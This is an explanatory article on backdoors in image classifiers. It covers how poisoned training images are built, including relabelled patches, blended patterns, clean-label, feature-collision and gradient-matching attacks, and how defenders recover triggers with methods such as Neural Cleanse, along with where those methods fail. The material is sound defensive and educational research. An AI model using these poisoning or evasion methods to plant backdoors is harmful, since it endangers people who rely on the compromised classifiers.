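# Reconstructing a poisoned image from one example and a backdoored image classifier

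## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what counts as recovering it?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "stop sign". A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a classifier and that appears only when the picture has a particular pattern or alteration, called the trigger. Attackers usually plant it by tampering with the examples the classifier learns from. In 2017, Gu and co-workers built a classifier that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the sign had a small yellow sticker on it. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, describes this early case.

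Someone who suspects a backdoor often has little more than the trained classifier. How much of the attack they can reconstruct depends on what they have and what they are trying to recover. They might look for any pattern that activates the backdoor, which may differ from the one the attacker used, or they might look for the attacker's exact pattern or the poisoned image the attacker added to the training data.

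### Weights, loss and gradients

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual kind of image classifier is a neural network, which passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights and adds up the results, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The network ends with one score per label, and the label with the highest score is its answer.

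The weights are set by training the network on a training set, which is a collection of pictures labeled with the right answers. *Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that sorts pictures of dogs, bears and humans. On pictures from outside the training set, being right about a third of the time is no better than guessing, while being right nine times in ten is good evidence that the network has learned something.

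Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The total loss is the sum of the losses on all the training pictures. For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, that sum has 60,000 terms, according to *Deep Learning and Geometric Deep Learning* (2023). The gradient lists a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss rises when that weight increases slightly. Training moves each weight a small step against its slope, recalculates the slopes, usually on a small random batch of pictures, and repeats.

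But the loss depends on the pictures as well as on the weights, so it has slopes in the pixels too. Take a classifier so small that its pictures have two pixels, a and b, and let it answer "target" whenever

s = 7a + 6b − 5

is above zero. Hold the picture still, and the slope of s with respect to the first weight is a, the brightness of the pixel. Hold the weights still, and the slope with respect to pixel a is 7, the weight. Brightening a is therefore the quickest way to push a picture towards "target", and anyone who has the weights can work that out without a single training picture.

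Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a blank image and kept the weights of a full-sized network fixed while changing the pixels step by step to raise the score of one chosen class. The resulting images were jumbled but understandable, showing several aspects of the class at once. Searching a model for an unknown trigger relies on the same technique.

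### Adversarial perturbations

The image gradient can also be used to fool a network. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that a barely perceptible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it. They computed the change by maximising the network's error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different pictures. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations.

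A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast way to compute them and an explanation of why they exist. The method takes the slope of the loss at every pixel value, keeps only its sign, and shifts all the values at once by the same small amount in the direction that hurts. On MNIST, with shifts of 0.25, a simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered digits wrong. (MNIST digits are practically black and white, so people can still read them after a shift of that size.)

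Their explanation is that small changes add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values and each weight has size 0.01. Shifting every value by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image, makes no visible difference. If each shift is in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by about 5.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.015.

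A classifier can have adversarial perturbations even if no attacker interfered with its training. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that even untrained networks with random weights very probably have adversarial perturbations close to a given picture, and that a single gradient step finds one. Their proof covers two-class networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions. It doesn't cover the popular ReLU activation, though they conjecture that similar ideas would work there.

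*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single, nearly invisible pattern can change the label an unpoisoned network gives to most natural images. This is close to what a trigger does. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish the two by saying that a trigger works on any input and on any model trained on the poisoned data, whereas perturbations that work across inputs and models tend to be less effective, but this is only a difference of degree. If an investigator follows the image gradient towards a suspected class and finds a pattern that works, the pattern may be a result of the attack, or it may be one that would have worked on the network anyway.

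### The two conditions of a backdoor

Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, write the attacker's aim as two equations. Let f be the classifier after poisoning, τ the operation that puts the trigger on a picture, and y_t the target class, the label that the attacker wants triggered images to receive. Then

f(x) = y for a clean picture x with correct label y, and

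f(τ(x)) = y_t for the same picture with the trigger on it.

The first condition means that an owner who only checks accuracy on clean pictures will not notice the backdoor. To meet both conditions, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures and returns them to the training set, either with the label changed to y_t or, in clean-label poisoning, with a label that a human would still call correct. The altered pictures with their labels are the poisoned samples, and their share of the training set is the poisoning rate. According to *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, rates of 1% and 5% are the most common in the research literature.

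Researchers measure the second condition by the attack success rate (ASR). *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) defines it as the probability that the classifier assigns a picture from outside the target class to the target class once the picture carries the trigger. If pictures already in the target class counted, a trigger that did nothing would score 10% in a test with ten equally common classes.

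Even a model with no backdoor can classify some triggered images as the target class by ordinary error, so the baseline rate is not quite zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured this rate in models trained on entirely clean labels and found that it was 0.1% for trucks classified as deer and 6.1% for dogs classified as cats.

At the upper end, 100% is ideal but not required. The table lists four backdoored models that Sun and Kolter collected or retrained from earlier work for *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (2023). ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

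| Model | Planted trigger | Classes | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI | polygon, 1,126 pixels | 38 | 100% | 100% |
| HTBA (ImageNet) | coloured square, 900 pixels | 2 | 95% | 54% |
| Blind-P (ImageNet) | pattern of 9 pixels | 1,000 | 69.26% | 99.29% |
| Blind-S (ImageNet) | single pixel | 1,000 | 68.06% | 79.73% |

### The patch formula

All four of these triggers are patches, small patterns laid over part of the picture. The usual formula for a patch is

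x' = (1 − m) · x + m · p

where x is the clean picture, p the pattern, and m the mask, a map of values from 0 to 1 that fixes how strongly the pattern replaces each pixel. The multiplication goes pixel by pixel. Here is a grey picture of nine pixels with a white pattern (p = 1 everywhere) in the lower right corner:

```
clean picture x      mask m             triggered x'
0.2  0.4  0.6        0    0    0        0.2  0.4  0.6
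0.2  0.4  0.6        0    0    0.5      0.2  0.4  0.8
0.2  0.4  0.6        0    0.5  1        0.2  0.7  1.0
```

Where the mask is 0, the picture doesn't change. At the right of the middle row, the mask is 0.5, so the new value is half of 0.6 plus half of 1, or 0.8. In the corner, the mask is 1, so the pattern completely replaces the picture.

The formula does not fit every trigger. A trigger can also be a colour filter or a slight warp of the whole image, which a search for a small patch is not designed to find.

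### Four things that reconstruction can mean

An investigator may want only a working trigger, which is any pattern that makes the classifier assign most images to the target class. Recovering the planted trigger, the one the attacker used, is more demanding. Someone who has a triggered image may want to recover its clean version. Someone who wants to know what happened to the training data will want the poisoned sample itself, meaning the image and label that went into the training set.

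A working trigger is the easiest to check, by putting the pattern on some clean pictures and counting how many the classifier assigns to the target class. But the count doesn't show whether the pattern is the planted trigger, and the two-pixel classifier from above, s = 7a + 6b − 5, shows why. Suppose clean pictures of the target class have a bright pixel a, at 0.8 or more, and neither pixel goes above 0.2 in any other clean picture. The weight of 7 comes from those clean pictures, and the weight of 6 comes from pictures the attacker added with a white pixel b and the target label.

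This classifier makes no mistakes on clean pictures. Those of the target class score at least 0.6, and all others score at most −2.4. Turning pixel b white makes every picture score at least 1, so the planted trigger has an ASR of 100%. Turning pixel a white instead makes every picture score at least 2, so a pattern that is just as small, and that the attacker never used, also has an ASR of 100%. An investigator who follows the gradient will come to pixel a first, because the gradient is 7 there and 6 at pixel b, and will report a white dot in the wrong place. Pixel a would also work in a model that nobody had poisoned, and such a pattern is called a natural backdoor.

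The same thing happens in real networks. Sun and Kolter ask that a recovered trigger have both a high ASR and high fidelity, meaning that it looks close to the true trigger. On Blind-S, where the planted trigger is one pixel with an ASR of 79.73%, the best version of their method produced patterns with an average ASR of 99.53%. A plain gradient search, with no protection against adversarial noise, reached 84.89%. Both beat the attacker's own trigger, but Sun and Kolter say that their method did not recover the exact original, although it put a similar high-contrast pattern in the right corner. The recovered patterns had some advantage, because the search could make changes five to ten times as large as the planted pixel. Even so, ASR alone seems insufficient to identify the planted trigger. Goldblum and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which a different Sun and co-workers built several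 distinct triggers for an already backdoored model without knowing the original.

An investigator who knows the mask m and the pattern p can recover part of the clean image by solving for x: x = (x' − m · p) / (1 − m). For the pixel at the right of the middle row, this gives (0.8 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.6, which is correct. In the corner, the mask is 1, so the formula divides by zero. The original value there is lost, and any method that fills it in is guessing from the surrounding pixels, though the guess may look natural.

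Recovering the poisoned sample is harder still, because complete knowledge of m and p gives the trigger but not which photographs the attacker added it to. In some clean-label attacks, the poisoned image does not show the trigger.

### What the investigator holds

An investigator first needs to establish what access they have to the model. With the weights, they can compute image gradients exactly. With query access, they can only submit pictures and look at the outputs, so they have to estimate the gradients. Brightening each value of a 224-by-224 RGB picture in turn takes 150,528 queries for one rough gradient, and if the service returns only a label without probabilities, most of those queries will show no change.

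Abad and colleagues use security terms to describe levels of access to a model. White-box access includes the weights, the training procedure and the training data, black-box access allows only queries, and grey-box access is anything in between. Someone who has downloaded a model without its training data has grey-box access.

If a defender has the training set, the task is to pick out the poisoned samples in it. Goldblum and colleagues point out that such methods don't help someone who had the whole training done elsewhere. Without the training set, most defences rely on clean images. Abad and colleagues call this a standard assumption in the literature, but they object to methods that need clean images from the training set itself, which people who download a public model rarely have. They prefer methods that can use other images of the same kind.

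The investigator at the far end has a single example, which can mean two different problems. In the title of Sun and Kolter's paper, the single image is clean, so the investigator knows x and has to find m and p. The image contains no trace of the attack, so all the information about the trigger has to come from the model. The image also has to be one on which the backdoor works. The polygon in the TrojAI model affected only certain classes, so a clean image from another class would have been a poor starting point.

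An investigator with a triggered image knows x', which contains at least part of the trigger, but not how to separate the trigger from the original picture. Each pixel gives one equation with three unknowns, so a value of 0.8 may be an untouched 0.8, a half-transparent white over 0.6, or an opaque patch of exactly that grey. To help separate them, the investigator can cover part of the image and see whether the model's label changes. This test doesn't help with a clean picture.

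A single misclassified picture is harder to interpret. If a classifier calls a dog a cat, the picture may carry a trigger too faint to see, or it may be an ordinary mistake, like those behind the 6.1% error rate in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, where the model had learned only from clean labels.

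## How are poisoned training images made?

A poisoned training image need not contain the trigger, although a triggered image must. In some attacks, the attacker visibly pastes the trigger onto the training images. Someone who recovers one of these images has the trigger. In other attacks, the training images contain only small changes that look nothing like the trigger, so someone who recovers one might not even recognise that it is poisoned.

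### A patch and a new label

The simplest method is to paste a small patch on some of the training images and change their labels to the target class. Gu and co-workers, who built the stop-sign classifier, first tried this on MNIST digits in *BadNets* (2017). One of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, where clean digits are always dark. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. The worst of these networks still had an ASR of 99.91%, and accuracy on clean digits fell only slightly. They reported success at a poisoning rate of 10%.

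For traffic signs, BadNets used a set of 8,612 pictures and patches about the size of a Post-it note. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed limit signs, and 94.2% of those with a picture of a bomb. It also classified a photo of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck on it as a speed limit sign, with 95% confidence.

Gu and co-workers assumed that the attacker controls the whole training process, so they had little reason to look for the smallest number of poisoned images that would work. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes. They needed only about 75 poisoned images, or 0.15% of the training set, to create a very effective backdoor.

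A poisoned picture made this way gives an investigator the most evidence, because it contains the whole trigger at full strength and is labeled with the target class. The label is also visibly wrong, such as "bird" on a picture of a truck. Tsipras and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean pictures and used its loss to rank a training set that included 100 poisoned pictures. Among the 300 or so pictures with the highest loss, about 20 were poisoned, and many of those had obviously wrong labels.

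### Why the network learns the trigger so readily

Suppose an attacker puts the same white square on a hundred pictures of dogs, trucks and birds and labels them all "cat". The rest of the training set contains thousands of clean dogs, trucks and birds with their proper labels, so the network can't use the objects to predict the "cat" label on the hundred pictures. The square is the only thing those pictures share, and no clean picture has the square with a different label.

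Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, put this in terms of the last layer of the network. The earlier layers turn a picture x into a shorter list of numbers f(x), called its features. The last layer has a list of weights w and a constant b for each class, and the class score is w · f(x) + b. If the trigger shifts the features by δ, the target class t beats another class j whenever

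(w_t − w_j) · f(x) + (w_t − w_j) · δ + (b_t − b_j) > 0.

For a clean dog, the middle term is missing, and the other two must add up to less than zero or the network will classify the dog as a cat. If they add up to −4, training has to make the middle term larger than 4 for a poisoned dog, which it can do by turning the target's weights towards δ. This doesn't change the scores of clean dogs, because they don't contain δ.

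The size of the training steps also helps. When the network gives the target label probability q, a poisoned picture moves that label's weights in the direction of the picture's features with strength 1 − q. At q = 0.01 the strength is 0.99, compared with 0.05 for a clean picture that the network already gets right with probability 0.95, so poisoned pictures have about 20 times the effect at first. The objects in them differ and move the weights in different directions, but δ is roughly the same in every poisoned picture, so its effects add up.

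A fixed patch is much simpler than a dog, which can face either way, lie down or stand behind a fence. Gu and co-workers found filters in the first layer of their MNIST networks that responded only to the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks, where the patch varied in size and angle, they found no such filters in the first layer, but three groups of neurons near the end of the network were active only when the patch was in the picture.

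The network doesn't have to learn the exact patch the attacker drew. It may use only part of the pattern, if that part is enough to tell the poisoned pictures from the clean ones.

### A faint pattern over the whole picture

The attacker can also spread the trigger thinly over the picture. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, blended a second image into each poisoned picture:

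x' = (1 − α) · x + α · p

This is the patch formula with the mask set to the same value α everywhere. If α is 0.2 and the pattern is white, a pixel of 0.6 becomes 0.68. Because α is less than 1, an investigator who knows the pattern and α can recover every original pixel, apart from rounding error.

Chen and colleagues added 115 poisoned images to about 600,000 images of 1,283 people's faces, a poisoning rate of roughly 0.02%. One pattern they used was random coloured noise, which is hard to notice in a photograph even at a fifth of full strength. With this pattern, the attack success rate was 97.43%. Accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a model trained without poisoned images.

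The 97.43% came from test pictures with the noise at half strength, though. When the noise was as faint as in the training pictures, the ASR was 53.74%. An attacker can train with a faint trigger and use a strong one later, so any comparison of a recovered training image with a triggered image would have to allow for the pattern in the training image being possibly much weaker.

They also tried glasses as triggers. With medium-sized purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned pictures gave an ASR of around 90%, while no other glasses they tested activated the backdoor. The model seems to have learned something fairly specific, but a handful of glasses is a small sample of the patterns that a gradient search can reach.

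### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Goldblum and colleagues point out that changing labels requires access to the labelling. An attacker who only posts pictures online for others to collect may not have that access. An alternative is to put the patch on pictures that already belong to the target class and leave their labels unchanged.

Tsipras and colleagues tried adding the patch to correctly labeled images and found that this hardly works. Even with the patch on 25% of the target class, the attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. The network can predict the label "bird" from the bird itself, so it learns to rely very little on the patch.

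To solve this, they made the bird harder to recognise before adding the patch. In one version they used a generative model, a network that produces pictures, to blend the bird slightly towards another class. In the other they added an adversarial perturbation, computed on a separate network, that a person barely notices. With the perturbations, 75 poisoned pictures (1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set) gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. Standard accuracy didn't visibly change.

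They also measured the loss on the poisoned pictures during training. With the patch, the loss was as low as on clean pictures, and often lower, but it stayed high until the end of training when the patch was removed. The network had therefore never learned to recognise the objects in those pictures and relied on the patch instead. When they poisoned every picture of the target class, the network misclassified the entire class when the patch was missing.

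Adding a little random noise to the picture made the attack stronger, but adding a lot made it fail. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a very noisy picture has no other features competing with the patch, so the network learns only a weak link between the patch and the label, which a clearly visible dog overrides at test time. An adversarial perturbation instead adds traces of a wrong class, which the patch has to outweigh.

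A clean-label picture contains the patch, but its label is correct, so you can't detect the poisoning from the label. Even if someone removes the patch correctly, they get a perturbed version of the bird photograph rather than the original.

### Feature collision

Feature collision leaves the trigger out of the training picture. It works because a network condenses a picture into features, which are far fewer numbers than the picture has pixel values, so two pictures that look completely different to a person can have almost the same features.

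Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used this to attack one chosen picture t, for example a particular fish that the network should call a dog. They started from an ordinary picture of a dog, d, and looked for the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β · ‖x − d‖².

The first term is small when the network represents x much as it represents the fish. The second is small when x still looks like the dog to a person, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A person labels the resulting image "dog". When the network then learns to classify it as a dog, the boundary between the classes moves so that the real fish falls on the dog side.

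In their first experiment, they took a network trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layer, on 900 pictures of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned picture. They repeated the attack with 1,099 different target pictures and it succeeded every time, while accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average. They attribute the 100% success rate partly to the network having more weights to adjust (2,048) than training pictures (1,801), which let it fit every picture, including the poisoned one.

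A single poisoned picture failed when all the layers were trained, because the early layers changed until the poisoned dog no longer had the features of the fish. On CIFAR-10, the attack used 50 poisoned pictures, each overlaid with a faint copy of the target picture. It worked about 60% of the time when the goal was to make the network call a bird a dog.

This attack has no trigger, because it changes the label of one unaltered picture. An investigator therefore has no pattern to look for, and recovering anything from the model is a separate problem from trigger inversion. The faint overlay may help the investigator, because a picture poisoned that way contains a visible trace of its target picture.

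*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2019) adapts feature collision to create a backdoor. If the attacker wants the network to classify slot machines with a patch as terriers, each poisoned picture looks like a terrier and has the label "terrier", but its features are close to those of a slot machine with the patch. The network learns to associate those features with the label "terrier", even though no training image shows the patch.

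They tested ten pairs of ImageNet classes with 800 clean pictures per class and 100 poisoned ones, about 6% of the training set. They again trained only the last layer. The patch covered less than 2% of the picture and could appear anywhere. It changed the backdoored model's label for 56.3% of the triggered images, compared with 1.3% for a clean model. The ordinary attack, which puts the visible patch on relabelled training pictures, reached 57.6% with the same number of poisoned pictures, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective here.

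The attack works less well with more classes. In a 20-class network, the attack success rate was 69.3% for triggered images from one chosen class, but 30.7% when the patch was supposed to work on every class, because a few hundred poisoned images can't imitate the features of patched images from every class.

An investigator who perfectly recovered one of these training pictures would see a terrier with the label "terrier". Saha and colleagues also ran a detection method that looks for outliers among the features of the target class. In eight of the ten pairs it found none of the 100 poisoned pictures, even though they had specified which class to search.

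### Gradient matching

Feature collision relies on the network's features staying fixed, but they change when the whole network is trained from scratch. Gradient matching instead optimizes the poisoned images' effect on the weight updates during training.

Training updates a network's weights by following the gradient, so an attacker can use a network of their own to compute the update that a triggered image with the target label would cause. They then make small changes to ordinary, correctly labelled pictures until the combined gradient of those pictures points the same way. A network that trains on these pictures updates its weights roughly as if it had trained on the triggered image with the target label.

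The two-pixel classifier from earlier, s = 7a + 6b − 5, shows how this can spread the signal. Each weight's slope is the brightness of its pixel, so training on a picture with b = 1 and the target label raises the second weight. Ten pictures with b = 0.1 and the same label together raise it by the same amount if the classifier is equally wrong about each, and none of them has a white dot. In a deep network, the slopes depend on the pixels through many layers, so the same change in the weights can come from pixel changes that don't resemble the trigger.

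*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) targeted single, unaltered test images, as Poison Frogs did, and used gradient matching to make the poisoned training images. Its method was the first poisoning method to cause a chosen misclassification in modern networks trained from scratch on full-sized ImageNet. The changes were nearly imperceptible and affected only a small part of the training data.

In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) extended the idea to triggers. They say that the attack by Saha and colleagues is ineffective against networks trained from scratch, and that Sleeper Agent was the first hidden-trigger attack to work on such networks. They demonstrated it on ImageNet and in black-box settings. To achieve this, they also had to select which images to alter and retrain their own network while altering them.

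The backdoor in such an attack comes from the combined effect of all the poisoned images, so an investigator who recovers one image has only a small part of the attack. Each image alone may look like a clean photograph with a little noise.

### Filters, warps and triggers that differ for every picture

The attacks described so far use a fixed pattern or no trigger. An attacker can also transform the whole picture, for example with an Instagram-style colour filter, and relabel the result.

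Some filters still fit the patch formula. A filter that fades every pixel value x to 0.8x + 0.1 is the same as a mid-grey pattern with a mask of 0.2 everywhere. A sepia filter doesn't fit, because each new red value also depends on the old green and blue values.

WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran published in 2021, bends the picture slightly, as if someone had printed it on rubber. The attacker picks one map of small displacements and uses it on every poisoned picture. Here is a row of six pixels in which each new value comes from half a pixel further to the right:

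```
before    0.2   0.2   0.2   0.8   0.8   0.8
after     0.2   0.2   0.5   0.8   0.8   0.8
change    0     0     0.3   0     0     0
```

Warping changes pixel values only where a picture has detail, such as at an edge. The transformation is the same for all pictures, but their edges are in different places, so subtracting the clean picture from the warped one gives a different result each time. In a patch of clear sky, the difference is zero. One warped picture therefore shows the displacements only where it has some detail.

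Other triggers are designed to differ from picture to picture. Li and co-workers presented a method at the ICCV computer vision conference in 2021 that uses a second neural network to hide a short piece of text in each picture as faint noise. The noise depends on the picture, even if the text stays the same. The notation in the 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* allows for this by giving each poisoned picture its own trigger settings.

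Such triggers are a particular problem for recovery. The noise an investigator isolates from one triggered image may do nothing on another. The triggered images share only the network that made their noise, and the attacker keeps that network. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) observed that most defences of the time assumed a fixed pattern in a fixed place, an assumption that varying triggers break.

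Networks learn these subtle triggers quite well. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested triggers including a chessboard pattern that changes pixel values by 3/255, a single pixel changed by 75/255, small noise that depends on the image, and a reduction in the number of colours. Each attack used the lowest poisoning rate that gave an attack success rate of about 90%.

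### How few poisoned pictures are enough

The relabelled attacks on CIFAR-10 and on faces needed between 57 and 115 poisoned pictures for a strong backdoor. Because the training sets differed greatly in size, this was between 0.01% and 0.15% of the training set. The absolute number may be more useful than the percentage, although it also depends on how many clean pictures have the same label. In the face experiment, the average person had about 470 pictures, so the 115 poisoned ones would have made up a fifth of that person's pictures but only 0.02% of the training set.

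More recent figures are similar. *RPP* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which a poisoning rate of 0.3% gave an ASR above 95% on training sets where some classes were much larger than others. When the researchers kept the rate fixed and made the trigger smaller than their detection method is guaranteed to catch, they found it hard to keep the ASR high with any of the attacks they tried.

Their further claim that a backdoor with an ASR below 50% needs no defence seems too relaxed. Chen and colleagues photographed five people in real reading glasses from five angles each. With 80 poisoned pictures in the training data, the system mistook each of the five for the target person from at least one angle. So even if a backdoor in a face recognition system has an ASR of only 20%, an intruder may be able to get in by turning their head.

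A larger trigger or more poisoned pictures can greatly increase the ASR. Saha and colleagues varied the width of their patch on pictures 224 pixels wide. The ASR was 37.0% at 15 pixels, 56.3% at 30 and 88.2% at 60, though a 60-pixel patch sometimes covers the object. Increasing the number of poisoned pictures from 50 to 400 raised the ASR from 39.5% to 78.6%. Chen and colleagues found that, among faintly blended glasses, thin black frames needed about ten times as many poisoned pictures as purple sunglasses, which cover more of the face.

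The patch's position matters mainly because many training programs flip and crop the pictures at random, which can move or cut off a patch in a corner. When Tsipras and colleagues trained that way, a clean-label patch in one corner became essentially useless, but copies in all four corners worked better than they had without the flips and crops.

The choice of pattern can make an even larger difference. Chen and colleagues also attacked a face network in which only the last layer was new. With a faint Hello Kitty as the pattern, the attack took 1,154 poisoned pictures to reach an ASR of 92.70%, but with random noise it took 11 to reach 99.86%. The earlier layers, trained on clean faces, apparently already responded strongly to the noise and weakly to Hello Kitty.

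Researchers often poison far more of the training data than an attacker would need to. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) used a white square of 3 by 3 pixels at poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (2025), a trigger made of two accessories, such as a hat and a bow tie, had an attack success rate of 99.95%, but 20 of every 32 pictures in each training step contained at least one of the accessories. A method that recovers triggers from models like these may not work on a model that learned its backdoor from 75 pictures.

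The table lists the constructions in their usual form. An attacker can combine some of them, for instance by using a filter without changing labels.

| Construction | Label changed? | Trigger present in the training image? | Same trigger for all images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelled patch | Yes | Yes, at full strength | Yes |
| Blended pattern | Yes | Yes, often fainter than at test time | Yes |
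| Clean-label patch | No | Yes, on a perturbed picture | Yes |
| Feature collision aimed at one picture | No | No trigger exists; sometimes a faint copy of the target picture | Not applicable |
| Feature collision with a hidden trigger | No | No | Yes |
| Gradient matching aimed at one picture | No | No trigger exists | Not applicable |
| Gradient matching with a hidden trigger | No | No | Yes |
| Colour filter or warp | Yes | Yes, across the whole picture | Same transformation, different pixel changes |
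| Sample-specific noise | Yes | Yes, but faint | No |

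## How do defenders search a model for an unknown trigger?

A defender who has only a trained model doesn't know which of these constructions an attacker used, or whether there was an attacker. The usual approach, trigger inversion, is to suspect each class in turn and use the image gradient to compute a pattern that makes the model predict that class. The pattern has to work on a whole set of clean pictures, called the support set, because a pattern that works on only one picture may be an ordinary adversarial perturbation.

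The search is difficult because every class has some working trigger. If you paste an opaque photograph of a cat over every picture, any decent classifier will label them all "cat". The defender therefore needs a way to compare the patterns for different classes and tell which, if any, is suspicious.

### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, compared the patterns by size. They used the patch formula with both the mask m and the pattern p unknown, and for each suspected class y_t they minimised

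ℓ(y_t, f((1 − m) · x + m · p)) + λ · |m|

over the pictures x in the support set. Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the loss for the label y_t. The size |m| is the sum of all the mask values. An opaque patch of 4 by 4 pixels has size 16, and so does a half-transparent patch of 32 pixels. A real patch either covers a pixel or doesn't, but a gradient search has to change the mask a little at a time, so the mask can take any value from 0 to 1.

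The penalty weight λ is the amount each opaque pixel in the mask adds to the objective. If λ is 0.01, removing one opaque pixel lowers the penalty by 0.01, which improves the objective as long as the loss rises by less than that. The mask stays larger than it needs to be if λ is too low, and shrinks until the pattern stops working if λ is too high.

Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern kept working on more than 99% of the clean pictures. They raised λ to shrink the mask further when the rate was above 99%, and lowered it when the rate fell below. The classes can then be compared by the size of their patterns, because every finished pattern meets the same success rate. The researchers found that detection didn't depend much on the exact percentage.

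A pattern that moves pictures into a class without a backdoor has to outweigh whatever the pictures show, which usually takes a lot of pixels. For the target class, the planted trigger is already a pattern that works. If that trigger is an opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels that works on nearly every picture, the smallest working pattern covers at most 16 pixels, however different the classes look. An unusually small mask therefore suggests a shortcut that the clean training pictures would not have produced.

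The smallest mask for the target class can be no larger than the planted trigger, although a gradient search may not find it. The argument also depends on the assumption that the other classes need much larger masks, which fails if the attacker used a large trigger or if the model has a natural backdoor.

### The outlier test

Suppose the search on a ten-class model returns these mask sizes, which have a median of 79:

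```
mask size           12   70   74   76   78   80   82   84   86   90
distance from 79    67    9    5    3    1    1    3    5    7   11
```

The median of the distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 5. Wang and colleagues divide each class's distance by 1.4826 times the MAD to get its anomaly index. For the class with size 12, this is 67 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 9.0. The next highest index is 1.5, for the class with size 90. They flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median mask size.

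The constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation, assuming that the sizes follow a bell curve. The standard deviation itself would work less well here because the suspicious class's size of 12 inflates it. The ten sizes have a mean of 73.2 and a standard deviation of 21.2, so the suspicious class is only 2.9 standard deviations below the mean. No class in a ten-class model can be more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, however small its mask.

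The MAD no longer reliably separates infected classes from clean ones when about half the classes have backdoors. If five classes had a mask size of 12 and the other five had 80, 82, 84, 86 and 90, the median would be 46, the MAD would be 34 and the index of each infected class would be only 0.7.

According to Wang and colleagues, a class with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. I would not read this as a 95% chance of a backdoor.

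If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would be more than two standard deviations below the middle. A clean model with ten classes would then have about a one in five chance of a false alarm, and one with 1,283 classes would have about 29 false alarms. Real mask sizes evidently don't follow a bell curve that closely, since none of the clean models that Wang and colleagues tested crossed the threshold. But in an infected model with 1,283 classes, the test flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the real target.

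### What Neural Cleanse found and where it fails

Wang and colleagues planted white squares as triggers in four models, one each for digits, traffic signs and two collections of faces, at poisoning rates of 10% to 20%. They also tested two backdoored face models from another research group. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six models. In the digit model, the search found a pattern of size 12 in the same corner as the planted trigger, which had size 16. Found patterns don't always resemble the planted ones this closely.

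A working trigger was enough to repair the models. Wang and colleagues put the found pattern on a fifth of the pictures in a small, clean training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained each model on that sample once. The ASR fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%. Retraining on clean pictures alone left the ASR above 93% in the four models they had poisoned themselves, so the found pattern must have contained information about the backdoor that the clean pictures lacked.

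The search is slow because it must run once for every class. For the model with 1,283 faces, it took 14.6 seconds per class, or 5.2 hours, and for the largest models up to 17 days. To save time, Wang and colleagues stopped after about ten rounds, when the list of classes with the smallest masks had mostly settled. They then finished the search only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for 100 random classes, which they needed to estimate the normal spread. The shortened search took 1.3 hours and gave nearly the same anomaly index, 3.92 instead of 3.91.

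The table shows how large a trigger could be, and how many classes could have their own backdoor, before the outlier test failed.

| Model | Classes | Largest trigger detected (share of picture) | Most infected classes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 10 | 18% | 3 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | about 19% | 8 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | not given | 24 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 39% | 375 |

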